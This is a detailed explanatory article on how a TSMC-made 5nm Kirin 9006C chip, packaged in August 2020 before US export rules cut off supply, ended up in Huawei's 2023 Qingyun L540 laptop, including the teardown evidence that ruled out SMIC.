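# The Kirin 9006C teardown: a TSMC-made 5nm chip in Huawei's Qingyun L540 laptop

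## How Huawei came to hold 5nm chips made in Taiwan, 2019 to 2020

The Kirin 9006C is a laptop processor from the Chinese electronics company Huawei. It came to public notice in December 2023, when Huawei listed the Qingyun L540 laptop with a "5nm" chip, and some observers concluded that a Chinese factory had learned to make such chips despite US export controls. The research firm TechInsights took the laptop apart and reported in *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made the chip, and that its package dated from week 35 of 2020, the last full week of August. About two weeks later, US rules required TSMC to stop supplying Huawei.

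### The companies and the terms

Many companies that sell advanced chips design them but pay another company, called a foundry, to manufacture them. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design subsidiary, designs phone and PC processors under the Kirin brand. It owns no advanced factory, so until September 2020 it sent its most advanced designs to TSMC. Huawei accounted for 14% of TSMC's sales in 2019, second only to Apple, according to Caixin Global's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020). Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), mainland China's leading foundry, raised money in Shanghai in July 2020 in the largest share offering on the mainland market in a decade. But Caixin Global noted at the time that SMIC lagged behind TSMC in the chips that Huawei's new products needed.

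Labels such as "7nm" and "5nm" refer to process nodes, or generations of chipmaking technology, and no longer measure any part of the chip. A smaller number generally means more transistors in the same area, but each foundry applies the labels to its own processes, so "5nm" on a product page does not show which foundry made the chip.

TSMC's first 5nm-class process, N5, uses extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints circuit patterns with light at a wavelength of 13.5 nm. EUV can print finer patterns in fewer steps than deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, which uses 193 nm light. China cannot buy EUV machines, so a 5nm chip from a Chinese foundry would have been a surprise.

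### The Entity List, May 2019

The first US measure against Huawei left its supply from TSMC largely intact. On 16 May 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates, including HiSilicon, on the Entity List, a register of organisations it regards as a risk to US national security or foreign policy. The bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cited, among other grounds, a 13-count US indictment that accused Huawei of breaking sanctions on Iran. Anyone sending a listed company an item "subject to" the US export regulations now needed a licence, and officials would presume against granting one.

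Most chips from a Taiwanese foundry were not subject to US export regulations. *The Commerce Department Modifies “Direct Product Rule”*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains why. A foreign-made chip escaped US control if it contained less than 25% controlled US content and also fell outside the foreign direct product rule, which extends export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. At that time the rule covered only products of technology that the US controlled for national security reasons. HiSilicon could therefore keep designing chips with American software, and TSMC could keep making them with American machines. The bar on HiSilicon making advanced chips came a year after the 2019 listing, not with the listing itself as TechNode (2022) wrote.

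### The foreign direct product rule, 15 May 2020

In *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List*, the U.S. Department of Commerce complained that Huawei was getting around the Entity List by ordering chips from overseas foundries that used US equipment. The department responded with a new version of the foreign direct product rule, written for Huawei, that took effect the day it was announced.

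The Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020) extended US export controls to chip designs that Huawei had produced with specified US software, such as the design tools engineers use to lay out circuits. It also covered chips that a foreign plant made to a Huawei design, if equipment essential to their production, including testing machines, was the product of specified US technology. In both cases, the supplier needed a licence if it knew that the goods were going to Huawei or a listed affiliate. TSMC used US equipment on its production lines, so it could not start making a new Kirin chip for Huawei without US government permission.

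Foundries already had Huawei chips in production on that date. The rule dealt with these in a savings clause, a provision that spares business already under way. A foundry could still deliver a chip of Huawei's design without a licence if:

- production of the chip had started before 15 May 2020; and
- the chip had left the foundry's country, or changed hands within it, by midnight on 14 September 2020.

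The clause did not limit how many chips Huawei could receive. The constraint was the number of wafers (the silicon discs on which a foundry makes chips, hundreds at a time) that TSMC had begun by mid-May and could finish in four months. According to the Commerce Department's press release, the allowance applied to foundries that had "initiated any production step", and the regulations' definition of production includes assembly and testing. Huawei could therefore lawfully receive a processor packaged in late August if work on it had begun before 15 May and it shipped within about two weeks of packaging.

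Four months was a tight deadline, and one company or association asked the Bureau to extend it to six months, to 15 November, as a more realistic production cycle. The Bureau refused, saying it had consulted many producers about the length and no other had asked for more time. Huawei may also have ordered early in anticipation of a rule change. Morrison Foerster points out that companies in its supply chain had been expecting one since early 2020.

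### The tightening of 17 August 2020

The May rule applied to Huawei's own designs, so Huawei might still buy finished processors from another designer. On 10 August, Fortune (2020) discussed the obvious candidate, MediaTek of Taiwan, whose chips TSMC also made. The magazine quoted an analyst who thought MediaTek was less exposed to US intervention.

That changed a week later, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), effective on 17 August, removed the condition about who had designed the chip. A foundry using the specified US equipment now needed a licence for any chip that would go into a Huawei product, and for any sale in which Huawei was the purchaser, intermediary or end user. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology*, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross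 justified the change by saying that Huawei had worked through third parties to obtain US technology. The Bureau also added another 38 Huawei affiliates to the Entity List.

The August rule covered wafers "whether finished or unfinished", so TSMC could not hand over half-made wafers after the deadline for another factory to complete. Officials would consider licences case by case only for goods limited to 4G and older networks, and kept the presumption of denial for anything with 5G.

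The August rule also had a savings clause, for production begun before 17 August, with the same deadline of 14 September. By TSMC's account, this clause allowed no additional chips for Huawei, because TSMC had started no new production for Huawei after 15 May.

### TSMC's last deliveries

TSMC described the cut-off to investors twice. In TSMC's *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020), held on 16 July, management said in reply to an analyst that it had accepted no new orders or production starts from Huawei since 15 May and did not plan to ship wafers after 14 September. The analyst expected shipments to Huawei to run "probably at elevated levels" until then. TSMC did not confirm or dispute this.

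On TSMC's *Q3 2020 Earnings Call* (2020), held on 15 October, another analyst asked whether the fourth-quarter forecast included any wafers for Huawei. The chief executive, C.C. Wei, said it included none. He would not discuss TSMC's licence applications, and he dismissed a report that the company had obtained a licence as "unfounded speculation". *TSMC Won't Sell Chips to Huawei in Fourth Quarter* (Jia, 2020) reports that shipments stopped on 15 September, the day after the deadline. TSMC was describing its own conduct, but it made these statements to investors on the record, and they fit the dates in the rules.

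Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, gave a matching account at an event in Shenzhen on 7 August 2020. Page's *US sanctions force Huawei to halt smartphone chip production* quotes him as saying that chip producers had "only accepted orders until May 15" and that production would close on 15 September. He added that this might be the last generation of high-end Kirin chips. He also regretted that Huawei had invested in designing chips but not in manufacturing them, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei Says Supply of Flagship Chipsets to End Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020).

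### The Kirin 9000

The chip that Yu was talking about was the Kirin 9000, which Huawei announced on 22 October 2020 for its Mate 40 phones. TSMC made it on N5. It is a system-on-chip, meaning that one piece of silicon holds the main processor together with graphics, a modem and other functions. Notebookcheck's *HiSilicon Kirin 9000* lists the main parts:

| Part | Kirin 9000 |
|---|---|
| Fastest processor core | 1 × Cortex-A77 at 3.13 GHz |
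| Other performance cores | 3 × Cortex-A77 at 2.54 GHz |
| Power-saving cores | 4 × Cortex-A55 at 2.05 GHz |
| Graphics | Mali-G78 with 24 cores |
| Modem | 5G, built in |

The Cortex and Mali designs come from the British company Arm, which licenses them to chip designers. At the launch, Huawei said the Kirin 9000 had 15.3 billion transistors, 30% more than the A14 chip in Apple's iPhone 12. PhoneArena described the Kirin 9000 as the first commercially available 5nm chip with a built-in 5G modem. Because of its 5G modem, the chip did not qualify for the case-by-case licensing that the August rule allowed for older networks.

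Huawei also sold a reduced version, the Kirin 9000E. It has the same eight processor cores at the same speeds, but Android Authority lists 22 graphics cores instead of 24 and one large AI core instead of two. Chipmakers often make such versions from chips they would otherwise throw away, by switching off the defective parts. If Huawei did this, it got more usable processors from a fixed number of wafers.

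The similarly named Kirin 9000S of 2023 is a different chip from the Kirin 9006C. SMIC made it on a 7nm-class process (TechInsights, *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s GFCV120 SMIC 7nm (N+2) FinFET Process*).

### How many chips Huawei received, and how long they lasted

TSMC's sales figures rule out a date before 2020 for Huawei's stock of 5nm chips, though some accounts give one. In the second quarter of 2020, all the revenue TSMC classed as advanced came from its 7nm and 16nm processes, leaving no visible 5nm sales. In the third quarter, the last in which TSMC could deliver to Huawei, 5nm made up 8% of wafer revenue. Apple's A14 was made on the same process, and TSMC did not break the figure down by customer.

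The size of the stock is much less certain. The usual estimate is about 10 million Kirin 9000 chips, enough for roughly half a year of phones. The Chinese newspaper Global Times published this figure in September 2020 and attributed it to one telecoms expert. MyFixGuide's *Huawei’s 5nm Kirin 9000 SoC only has 8.8 million units* attributes the same estimate to Huang Haifeng, an independent analyst, so the two reports probably share a source. When the phone launched, *Huawei somehow made enough Kirin 9000 chips to launch a new phone* reported that the true number was unknown and that estimates went up to ten million. Peter Richardson, of the market research firm Counterpoint, pointed out that even 10 million chips would make 10 million phones only if Huawei had all the other parts. For scale, Huawei sold more than 105 million smartphones in the first half of 2020.

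The lower estimate, 8.8 million chips, is rough. An industry insider writing as Mobile Chip Master multiplied about 22,000 wafers by about 400 good chips per wafer. Both inputs are round numbers without a named source, and a change of 50 good chips per wafer would move the total by 1.1 million. Neither this estimate nor the higher one came from Huawei or TSMC, and they support nothing more precise than several million chips, perhaps ten million.

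There is better evidence for when the phone chips ran out. Counterpoint tracks which companies' processors go into the world's smartphones, and its figures show HiSilicon's share shrinking over two years:

| Quarter | HiSilicon's share of smartphone chips |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2020 | 16%, its peak |
| Third quarter of 2021 | 3% |
| Second quarter of 2022 | 0.4% |
| Third quarter of 2022 | about zero |

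In December 2022 Counterpoint concluded that Huawei had "finished the inventory for the HiSilicon chipsets" (quoted in Asia Times). SiliconANGLE's *Huawei has finally depleted its stockpile of advanced chips for smartphones* (2022) reported that Counterpoint based this on retail sales data and enquiries among suppliers and sellers. The trend is hard to dispute, but the conclusion is an outside firm's inference, made without a count of the stock in Huawei's warehouses.

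The figure is also less precise than the headlines suggested. Yuan (2022) gives the last value as "almost zero", while other outlets printed 0%. When HiSilicon's share was 16%, Huawei was shipping 55.8 million phones a quarter, so a tenth of a percentage point could represent up to 350,000 chips, which rounding could hide. The share covers all HiSilicon phone chips, including older 7nm models, so it does not show when the last Kirin 9000 shipped. Because it covers only phones, it would also exclude any processors Huawei had kept back for laptops.

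## The laptop listing and the argument over who made its chip, December 2023

According to Counterpoint's sales data, Huawei had used up its advanced HiSilicon phone chips by late 2022. In early December 2023, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Huawei*, it began selling a laptop with a HiSilicon chip that it advertised as 5nm. The technology press argued about which foundry had made the chip but could not settle the question until the teardown results came out in January.

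### The Qingyun L540 and its listing

The Qingyun L540 is a 1.45 kg office laptop with a 14-inch screen and up to 16 GB of memory. Huawei Central's *Huawei Qingyun L540 notebook launched with 5nm Kirin 9006C processor* gives prices from 6,000 yuan (about US$845) to 8,130 yuan (about US$1,145), depending on memory, storage and software. Buyers chose between two Chinese Linux operating systems.

According to Gizmochina, Huawei sells Qingyun computers only to enterprises and government agencies in China, so ordinary shoppers could not buy the L540. Ganti (2023) wrote in *Huawei Qingyun L540* that this model was only for government agencies.

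Huawei described the Kirin 9006C on its website as "utilizing a 5nm process technology, eight cores", with a top speed of 3.13 GHz, according to the translation in Tom's Hardware's *China poised to break 5nm barrier*. Huawei also promised higher performance and lower power consumption, but did not name the foundry.

Huawei often advertises a chip's process node without naming the foundry. Its *全场景商用终端手册* (2023), a catalogue of its business devices, gives the node for three chips from the American designer Qualcomm, including a "5nm" Snapdragon 888 in a tablet, but does not name a foundry for any of them. A "5nm" label from Huawei therefore did not imply that a Chinese company had designed the chip, let alone made it.

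One phrase in the catalogue could have encouraged the idea that the chip was domestically made. Huawei promises that the core components of Qingyun devices are 自主可控, "independent and controllable", a stock expression for technology that foreign governments cannot cut off. But the laptops it describes in detail run on Intel processors, so this brand slogan was not evidence of where any particular chip came from.

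### The case for SMIC

Much of the speculation stemmed from Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. In September 2023 TechInsights took the phone apart for Bloomberg News and found that SMIC had made its processor, the Kirin 9000S, on N+2, SMIC's second-generation 7nm process. According to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s GFCV120 SMIC 7nm (N+2) FinFET Process Advanced CMOS Essentials*, TechInsights had not previously found a Chinese foundry using such an advanced process commercially, without EUV, for a complete system-on-chip.

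SMIC had just made a chip that many people thought export controls had put out of its reach, so a second surprise three months later did not seem absurd. On 13 December, Asia Financial reported rumours that Huawei had defied the sanctions again, this time at 5nm. The story, which Climateer Investing's *Chips* (2023) reposted, credited the Chinese outlet Kuai Technology with the first report.

Tom's Hardware, a computer hardware news site, gave the most detailed argument that SMIC could have made the chip, though it noted that nobody had independently confirmed this. Part of its argument was that it made little sense for Huawei to hold a massive quantity of premium processors for three years, since N5 had been TSMC's most advanced and most expensive process in 2020. The site also argued that Huawei could have put the Kirin 9000, which has a 5G modem, in a premium phone instead of an inexpensive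 laptop.

This reasoning depends on Huawei having had a large number of chips left, but a laptop line for offices and agencies needs far fewer chips than a flagship phone line. Some of the stock may also have been unfit for phones, since a chip with a faulty modem is of little use in a 5G phone but can still work in a laptop. There is no direct evidence that Huawei sorted its chips this way.

The point about phones is also evidence that SMIC didn't make the chip. A reader commenting below the article wrote that SMIC was already one to three months behind on the Kirin 9000S, so it had little reason to spend capacity on a low-yield laptop chip. The reader gave no source for the backlog. Still, if SMIC had been able to make 5nm chips, Huawei's best use for them would have been in its phones, where the Kirin 9000S was still 7nm.

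Tom's Hardware also relied on reports that SMIC was developing a 5nm process using only DUV lithography. SMIC had briefly mentioned a process beyond 7nm in late 2020, and an industry expert had discussed its 5nm ambitions in September 2022. More recently, an unnamed expert had told the trade publication The Elec that SMIC was "preparing a 5nm process through DUV". Tom's Hardware conceded that an anonymous commenter is not a particularly reliable source. Given these reports, SMIC was probably working on such a process, but none of them described mass production.

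### Could SMIC have printed a 5nm chip without EUV?

The size of the smallest pattern that a lithography machine can print follows from a standard formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

Pitch is the distance from a point on one line in a pattern to the same point on the next, and half-pitch is half that distance. The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus onto the wafer. The factor k1 covers the rest of the process, such as the illumination and the light-sensitive coating, and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure.

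Among the tools that SMIC could use, Tom's Hardware pointed to the Twinscan NXT:2000i, a DUV scanner from the Dutch company ASML. It is an immersion machine: a film of water between the lens and the wafer helps to raise the numerical aperture to 1.35. With a k1 of 0.266, the formula gives:

0.266 × 193 nm / 1.35 ≈ 38 nm

This matches the resolution of 38 nm or better that Tom's Hardware quotes for the machine. A single exposure can therefore print lines at a pitch of about 76 nm. Even at the theoretical limit for k1, the half-pitch would shrink only to about 36 nm, so DUV engineers need another way to make finer patterns.

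They use multiple patterning. In its simplest form, engineers split a dense pattern into several sparser ones and print them in turn, so that each new set of lines falls into the gaps between the earlier ones. In the ideal case, the pitch shrinks as follows:

| Method | Finest pitch with 193 nm immersion light |
|---|---|
| Single exposure | about 76 nm |
| Double patterning | about 38 nm |
| Triple patterning | about 25 nm |
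| Quadruple patterning | about 19 nm |

According to Tom's Hardware, double patterning is enough for 7nm-class chips, but 5nm-class chips need finer resolution, which triple or even quadruple patterning can provide. By that account, the tightest layers of a 5nm-class chip have a pitch below 38 nm. The formula gives a half-pitch of about 13 nm, or a pitch of about 26 nm, in one exposure for an EUV machine with 13.5 nm light, a numerical aperture of 0.33 and a fairly relaxed k1 of 0.32.

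The DUV route lowers yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Each additional pattern has to line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres, and each additional step can introduce a defect. These losses compound. If a process needs 30 extra steps and each one spoils 1% of the chips, about 74% (0.99 to the power of 30) of the chips that would otherwise have worked survive. If each step spoils 2%, only about 55% survive. Chipmakers therefore limit multiple patterning when they can. These percentages are illustrative and are not estimates of SMIC's actual yields.

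Poor yield makes each good chip more expensive but does not make production impossible, and a state-backed foundry might accept the expense for a small run of government laptops. Ganti's statement that SMIC was "incapable of fabricating 5 nm chips in its current state" may have been right in December 2023, but it does not follow from the optics. The Kirin 9006C's specifications and history were more useful evidence of who had made it.

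### The case for old stock

On 6 December Ganti described the Kirin 9006C as little more than a rebadged Kirin 9000E, the reduced version of TSMC's Kirin 9000. The specifications in Mujtaba's *Huawei Intros 5nm Kirin 9006C 8-Core SOC In Qingyun L540 Laptops* support this, listing the same eight processor cores as the Kirin 9000E, at the same speeds, and the same 22 graphics cores. Ganti's own list has two middle cores at 2.83 GHz instead of three at 2.54 GHz, but it adds up to only seven cores. Huawei advertised eight, so Mujtaba's list is probably correct. Mujtaba called the chip's architecture new, but Huawei had used the same core designs in 2020.

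Tom's Hardware also noticed the resemblance to the Kirin 9000 and pointed out that 3.13 GHz was close to the 3.20 GHz that Apple's M1 processor reached on TSMC's N5.

Matching specifications do not prove which foundry made the chip, because Huawei owned the design and could in principle have taken it to SMIC. But engineers lay out a chip for one particular manufacturing process, so moving it to another foundry would have meant redoing much of that work. The new version would also have been very unlikely to run at exactly the old speeds in all three groups of cores.

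Huawei did move to SMIC for the Kirin 9000S. TechInsights found that this chip had different markings, specifications and floorplans from the earlier Kirin 9000 series, and that it included home-grown processor and graphics cores. The Kirin 9006C had the same cores as the earlier series, running at the same speeds.

In *Huawei's 5nm chip in L540 NB could be inventory made by TSMC*, published in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, Liang and Lin suggested that the chip came from stock built up before the US ban. They noted that the Chinese site ITHome had found the same processor in another Huawei laptop, the Qingyun L420.

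Gizmochina dates the L420's launch to the end of 2021, two years before the L540. Before the launch, Notebookcheck's *Huawei Qingyun L420 with 5 nm Kirin 9006C SoC turns up* reported that the laptop had a Kirin 9006C made on a 5nm process, with eight cores and a top speed of 3.13 GHz. Hill's *Huawei's Latest Laptop Pairs DDR5 RAM with New 5nm SoC* gave nearly the same details from a leak on another Chinese site, My Drivers. Huawei made the same claims about the L540's processor in 2023.

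Even before anyone opened the laptop, this nearly settled who had made the chip. If SMIC had made the Kirin 9006C, it would have had to be producing 5nm chips by 2021, about two years before its 7nm chip appeared in the Mate 60 Pro. Counterpoint's figures show that Huawei's phone business was meanwhile running out of advanced processors. Huawei would hardly have let that happen if it had a working 5nm supplier in China. TSMC, however, had been making 5nm chips for Huawei in 2020.

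Huawei might still have changed foundries between the two laptops and kept the name Kirin 9006C. The identical speeds made that unlikely, but only a physical examination could rule it out. In January, TechInsights concluded "with high confidence" that TSMC had made the L540's chip.

Much of the confusion was avoidable. In December 2023 Tom's Hardware called the processor new and Ganti, writing for Notebookcheck, called it "never-before-seen". Both sites had reported on the L420 laptop and its Kirin 9006C two years earlier, but neither article mentioned the L420.

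### China's "safe and reliable" processor list, 26 December 2023

While the chip's origin was still in dispute, the Chinese government issued new rules for the L540's intended market. On 26 December the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center (CNITSEC), a state testing body, published a list of "safe and reliable" processors, operating systems and databases. The list is valid for three years, according to *计算机行业：信创采购标准出台，行业需求有望持续深化* (刘 and 张, 2023), a note from the broker Dongxing Securities.

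On the same day, the finance and industry ministries published purchasing standards that refer to these evaluations. Party and government offices at township level and above must include the evaluation in their requirements when they buy laptops, desktops and servers. The requirement covers both the processor and the operating system (卢, 罗 and 陈, 2025, *信创迎来发展新机遇，基础软件替换空间广阔*).

DatacenterDynamics counted 18 processors on the list, all from Chinese companies and none from American suppliers such as Intel and AMD. Lim (2024) reported in *Beijing reportedly doesn’t want Intel, AMD or Microsoft on its government computers* that a foreign chip company could apply only if it handed over its complete research and development documentation and code.

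Huawei had four of the 18 places. In *国测二期目录出炉，信创或迎供需共振*, 缪 (2024) counted six Huawei processors on the first two lists together, two of them new on the second, which leaves four on the first. Neither 缪 nor the press accounts name those four, so it is not clear from these sources whether the Kirin 9006C was one of them.

Even if it was, its inclusion would not show that a Chinese foundry had made it. The second list, from May 2024, has columns for the product, the company that submitted it and its security level, but none for the foundry. *安可测评结果出炉，信创订单有望释放* (何 and 黄, 2024) reproduces the list in full and says that the evaluation covers manufacturing and supply as well as design. The evaluators may therefore have considered where each chip came from, but buyers cannot tell from the published result, which would list a HiSilicon chip under HiSilicon's name whether TSMC or SMIC made it.

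The second list also includes Huawei's Kirin 9000C processor, which is a separate product from the Kirin 9006C. Tom's Hardware had used both names for the L540's chip in December.

Press reports sometimes treated Chinese design and Chinese manufacture as the same thing. DatacenterDynamics wrote that hardware "made in China" would replace Intel and AMD processors, although the list it described covered products developed by Chinese companies. The ambiguity continued as the scheme grew. When CNITSEC approved nine AI chips in May 2026, DIGITIMES's *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement* called them "China-made" in a picture caption and "China-designed" in the article.

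## What TechInsights found inside the laptop, January 2024

To find out who had made the chip, Bloomberg News commissioned a teardown from TechInsights, a Canadian firm that dismantles electronic products and sells its analyses to subscribers. TechInsights found that the processor was a TSMC chip from 2020. Taipei Times (2024) carried Bloomberg's story on 6 January 2024, about a month after the laptop went on sale.

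Neither Huawei nor TSMC commented to Bloomberg, according to the South China Morning Post's *Huawei teardown shows 5-nm laptop chip made in Taiwan, not China*. AJOT, an American trade journal that ran a longer version of the story, reported that SMIC's shares fell 2% in Hong Kong.

Both companies were silent, and the physical evidence comes from one laboratory, TechInsights, whose work few others could have checked. STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) wrote in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* that TechInsights had faced "virtually no credible competition for decades". They were launching a rival laboratory at the research firm SemiAnalysis, so they had an interest in criticising TechInsights. But TechInsights had no record of playing down SMIC's progress, and four months before the L540 teardown it had identified SMIC's 7nm chip in the Mate 60 Pro.

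### How a laboratory identifies a chip's maker

Each foundry's process produces transistors and wires of particular sizes, so engineers can identify the foundry by measuring them. They work roughly as follows:

1. They read the outside of the package, the housing that protects and connects the chip. It usually carries a part number and a date code.
2. They remove the package. Hutcheson, in *Huawei Strikes Back*, describes TechInsights' team stripping away the epoxy to reveal the die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits.
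3. They measure and photograph the die, and look for markings and other identifying features.
4. They cut through the die in two directions. One cut crosses the fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry current through a transistor. The other crosses the gates, the electrodes that switch the current on and off. Each cut exposes alternate layers of the wiring above.
5. They put the cut faces under an electron microscope and measure the pitch of the fins, gates and wires.
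6. They compare the results with chips whose maker they already know.

STEEL Team and colleagues warn that their smallest measurements come from only a few cuts and are approximate. Some of their published images cover only 321 nm, enough for five or six gates. One cut, aimed at graphics circuits, landed in the memory next to them.

TechInsights' work on the Mate 60 Pro shows why the measurements and reference chips matter. The die of the phone's Kirin 9000S measured 107 mm², only 2% more than the 105 mm² of TSMC's Kirin 9000, so die size did little to identify the process. TechInsights found that the chip was made with a more advanced process than SMIC's 14nm, but that its dimensions were larger than those of 5nm chips. The pitches of its gates, fins and lowest wires put it in the 7nm class. TechInsights also knew SMIC's earlier 7nm process, N+1, which it had found in a bitcoin-mining machine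 in July 2022.

TechInsights had an even better reference for the Kirin 9006C, because it had already analysed the Kirin 9000. That may help explain what TechInsights called the quickest turnaround in its team's history.

### The package and its markings

The Kirin 9006C's package was similar to the Kirin 9000's. Both processors use a package-on-package design, with the memory stacked on top of the processor. On its own, this is weak evidence that the same company made both dies, because a chip can be packaged by a company that didn't make its die, and the SMIC-made Kirin 9000S also uses a package-on-package design.

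The markings are more informative. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's 5nm Kirin 9006C laptop chip was reportedly produced by TSMC* gives them for the laptop chip and the Kirin 9000, and TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, n+2) Transistor Characterization Analysis* gives the first two codes for the Kirin 9000S:

| Chip | Part number | GFCV number | Date and place | Maker of the die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
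| Kirin 9000 | Hi36A0 | GFCV101 | date followed by TW | TSMC |
| Kirin 9006C | Hi36A0C | GFCV101 | 2035-CN | TSMC |
| Kirin 9000S | Hi36A0 | GFCV120 | – | SMIC |

The GFCV number is a better clue to the foundry than the part number. It is the same on the two TSMC chips and different on the SMIC chip, while Huawei used the part number Hi36A0 for chips from both TSMC and SMIC. Both numbers are Huawei's own labels, so only an examination of the silicon can confirm which foundry made the chip.

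The digits 2035 stand for week 35 of 2020, which ran from 24 to 30 August.

### The die

TechInsights' most important finding was that the die had the same process node and back-end-of-line (BEOL) stack as the Kirin 9000. The BEOL stack is the set of metal wiring layers above the transistors. The Kirin 9000S, for example, has 13 of these layers, twelve of copper and one of aluminium.

The foundry's process largely fixes the spacing of the lowest layers. The number and spacing of the higher layers depend much more on the design, and STEEL Team and colleagues note that two phone processors made on the same process can have very different stacks. A matching stack therefore suggests that two chips share a design as well as a process.

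The rumours of December 2023 were about an unannounced SMIC 5nm process, for which TechInsights had no reference chip. TechInsights therefore had to show that the Kirin 9006C matched a TSMC chip, since a difference from SMIC's 7nm chips would not have ruled out the rumoured process. A match would point to TSMC because SMIC would have been very unlikely to reproduce the wiring of a TSMC chip layer by layer.

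A later study, TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000 and Kirin 9006C Processors*, states that both products use "the same TSMC 5 nm processor die". Together, these findings justify the "high confidence" with which TechInsights named TSMC. The findings cover only the laptops TechInsights opened, but there is no evidence that Huawei put a different chip in others.

### How far apart N5 and N+2 are

TechInsights sells its detailed measurements, but other published figures show how much TSMC's N5 differs from SMIC's N+2. Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* took the N5 dimensions from electron-microscope images of Apple's A15 chip. For N+2, STEEL Team and colleagues give the cell height directly and the other dimensions relative to N+3, SMIC's next process. For instance, N+3 has a gate pitch of 57 nm, 9.5% less than N+2, so the N+2 gate pitch is about 63 nm (57 / 0.905).

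| Dimension | TSMC N5 | SMIC N+2 | Increase from N5 to N+2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 51 nm | about 63 nm | 24% |
| Pitch of the lowest wiring layer, M0 | 28 nm | about 40 nm | 43% |
| Pitch of the third wiring layer, M2 | 35 nm | about 42 nm | 20% |
| Height of a standard cell | 210 nm | 252 nm | 20% |

A standard cell is the basic building block of a chip's logic. TechInsights describes N+2's cells as six tracks high, meaning six M2 wires fit across each cell. Six tracks at 42 nm each give a cell height of 252 nm, so the two sources agree.

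Multiplying gate pitch by cell height gives a rough measure of the area that logic needs. This is about 10,700 nm² for N5 and 15,900 nm² for N+2, so the same logic takes up nearly 50% more area on N+2. SMIC could not have copied the Kirin 9000 die on N+2 at the same size.

N5's dimensions are less uniform than the table suggests. SemiWiki, a chip-industry site, also gives a minimum gate pitch of 51 nm. But Chen, in *2nd A15 teardown (TSMC N5) from Angstronomics*, notes that an earlier teardown of the A15 seemed to show no fin or M0 pitch below about 40 nm. Chen concludes that pitches on the same layer probably range from 28 to 40 nm. N5 also has larger cells for fast circuits, with a gate pitch of 57 nm and an M2 pitch of 40 nm, closer to N+2's dimensions.

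A single cut through one of those areas could mislead an engineer, but measurements from several parts of the die would not, because N+2 has no wires at a 28 nm pitch.

### When TSMC made the silicon

If the date code is accurate, the packager assembled the chip 15 to 21 days before 14 September 2020, the deadline for TSMC's last deliveries to Huawei. Bloomberg said it was unclear how Huawei had obtained a three-year-old processor. If TSMC had begun production before 15 May, the savings clause in the US rules explains it.

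The die is older than its package. ECIA, a trade association for the electronic components industry, puts the average manufacturing time for chips at 12 weeks, rising to more than six months for complex ones. Final assembly and testing can add four to eight weeks. Counting back from week 35 gives these starting dates:

| Time from start of production to packaging | Start of production in 2020 |
|---|---|
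| 12 weeks | 1 to 7 June |
| 16 weeks | 4 to 10 May |
| 20 weeks | 6 to 12 April |
| 26 weeks | 24 February to 1 March |

TSMC told investors that it had started no production for Huawei after 15 May. If so, at least 14 weeks passed between the start of production and packaging, so 12 weeks is too short. An average time in the factory, plus four to eight weeks for assembly and testing, suggests that production started in April or early May. That fits Tom's Hardware's date for the start of mass production on N5, early in the second quarter of 2020.

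These are averages for the whole industry and cannot date one wafer. Some of the testing comes after packaging, which would make the start a little later. TSMC may also have rushed Huawei's wafers. According to EmbeddedRelated, an engineering site, wafers spend most of their time in a factory waiting, so a foundry can save time by moving urgent ones up the queue.

The date code is also easier to falsify than the die because it is only a marking on the package. But the case for a 2020 manufacturing date does not depend on the code, since TSMC supplied Huawei with 5nm chips only in that year.

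### What "CN" implies

The date on the Kirin 9000 is followed by TW, for Taiwan, while the date on the Kirin 9006C is followed by CN, for China. Tom's Hardware concluded that the 9006C was probably packaged in China. TechInsights appears to agree, because the title of its comparison of the two chips refers to "Taiwanese and Chinese" packaging technology.

If that is right, the silicon had left Taiwan by the end of August, at least two weeks before the deadline. A plant in mainland China then packaged it. Packaging does not require a factory that can print 5nm circuits, so the letters CN are consistent with TSMC having made the die.

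TechInsights compares the Kirin 9000 and the Kirin 9006C to examine how US sanctions affected packaging, treating the first as a pre-sanctions chip and the second as a post-sanctions one. It dates the Kirin 9006C to 2023, the year it gives for the chip's release. But it also reads the package's date code as August 2020, before TSMC's deliveries stopped. The comparison can therefore show that Huawei was already using a packager in China, but not how Chinese packaging changed after the cut-off.

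### Why Huawei was still using the chip in 2023

Tom's Hardware wrote that it was unclear why Huawei had let such expensive silicon "lie unused for over three years". A reader commented that Huawei had already used the Kirin 9006C in the Qingyun L420. That laptop came out at the end of 2021, about 16 months after the packaging date. The earlier laptop doesn't explain why Huawei still had any of these chips in December 2023, a year after Counterpoint concluded that the company's phone chips had run out.

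Huawei may have reserved the Kirin 9006C chips for laptops. TechPowerUp suggested that Huawei had ordered them before the sanctions and kept them in a warehouse. AJOT notes that Huawei had been stockpiling vital chips, and that some online retailers advertised the L540 as meeting new data-security requirements for government bodies, though Huawei's site mentioned only its security features. With government customers and no replacement for TSMC, Huawei had a reason to hold some chips back.

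The part number offers some support for this. If the packager printed "Hi36A0C" in August 2020, Huawei had set these chips apart from its phone processors before it launched the Kirin 9000 that October. This inference rests on a single letter, and Huawei has not confirmed it.

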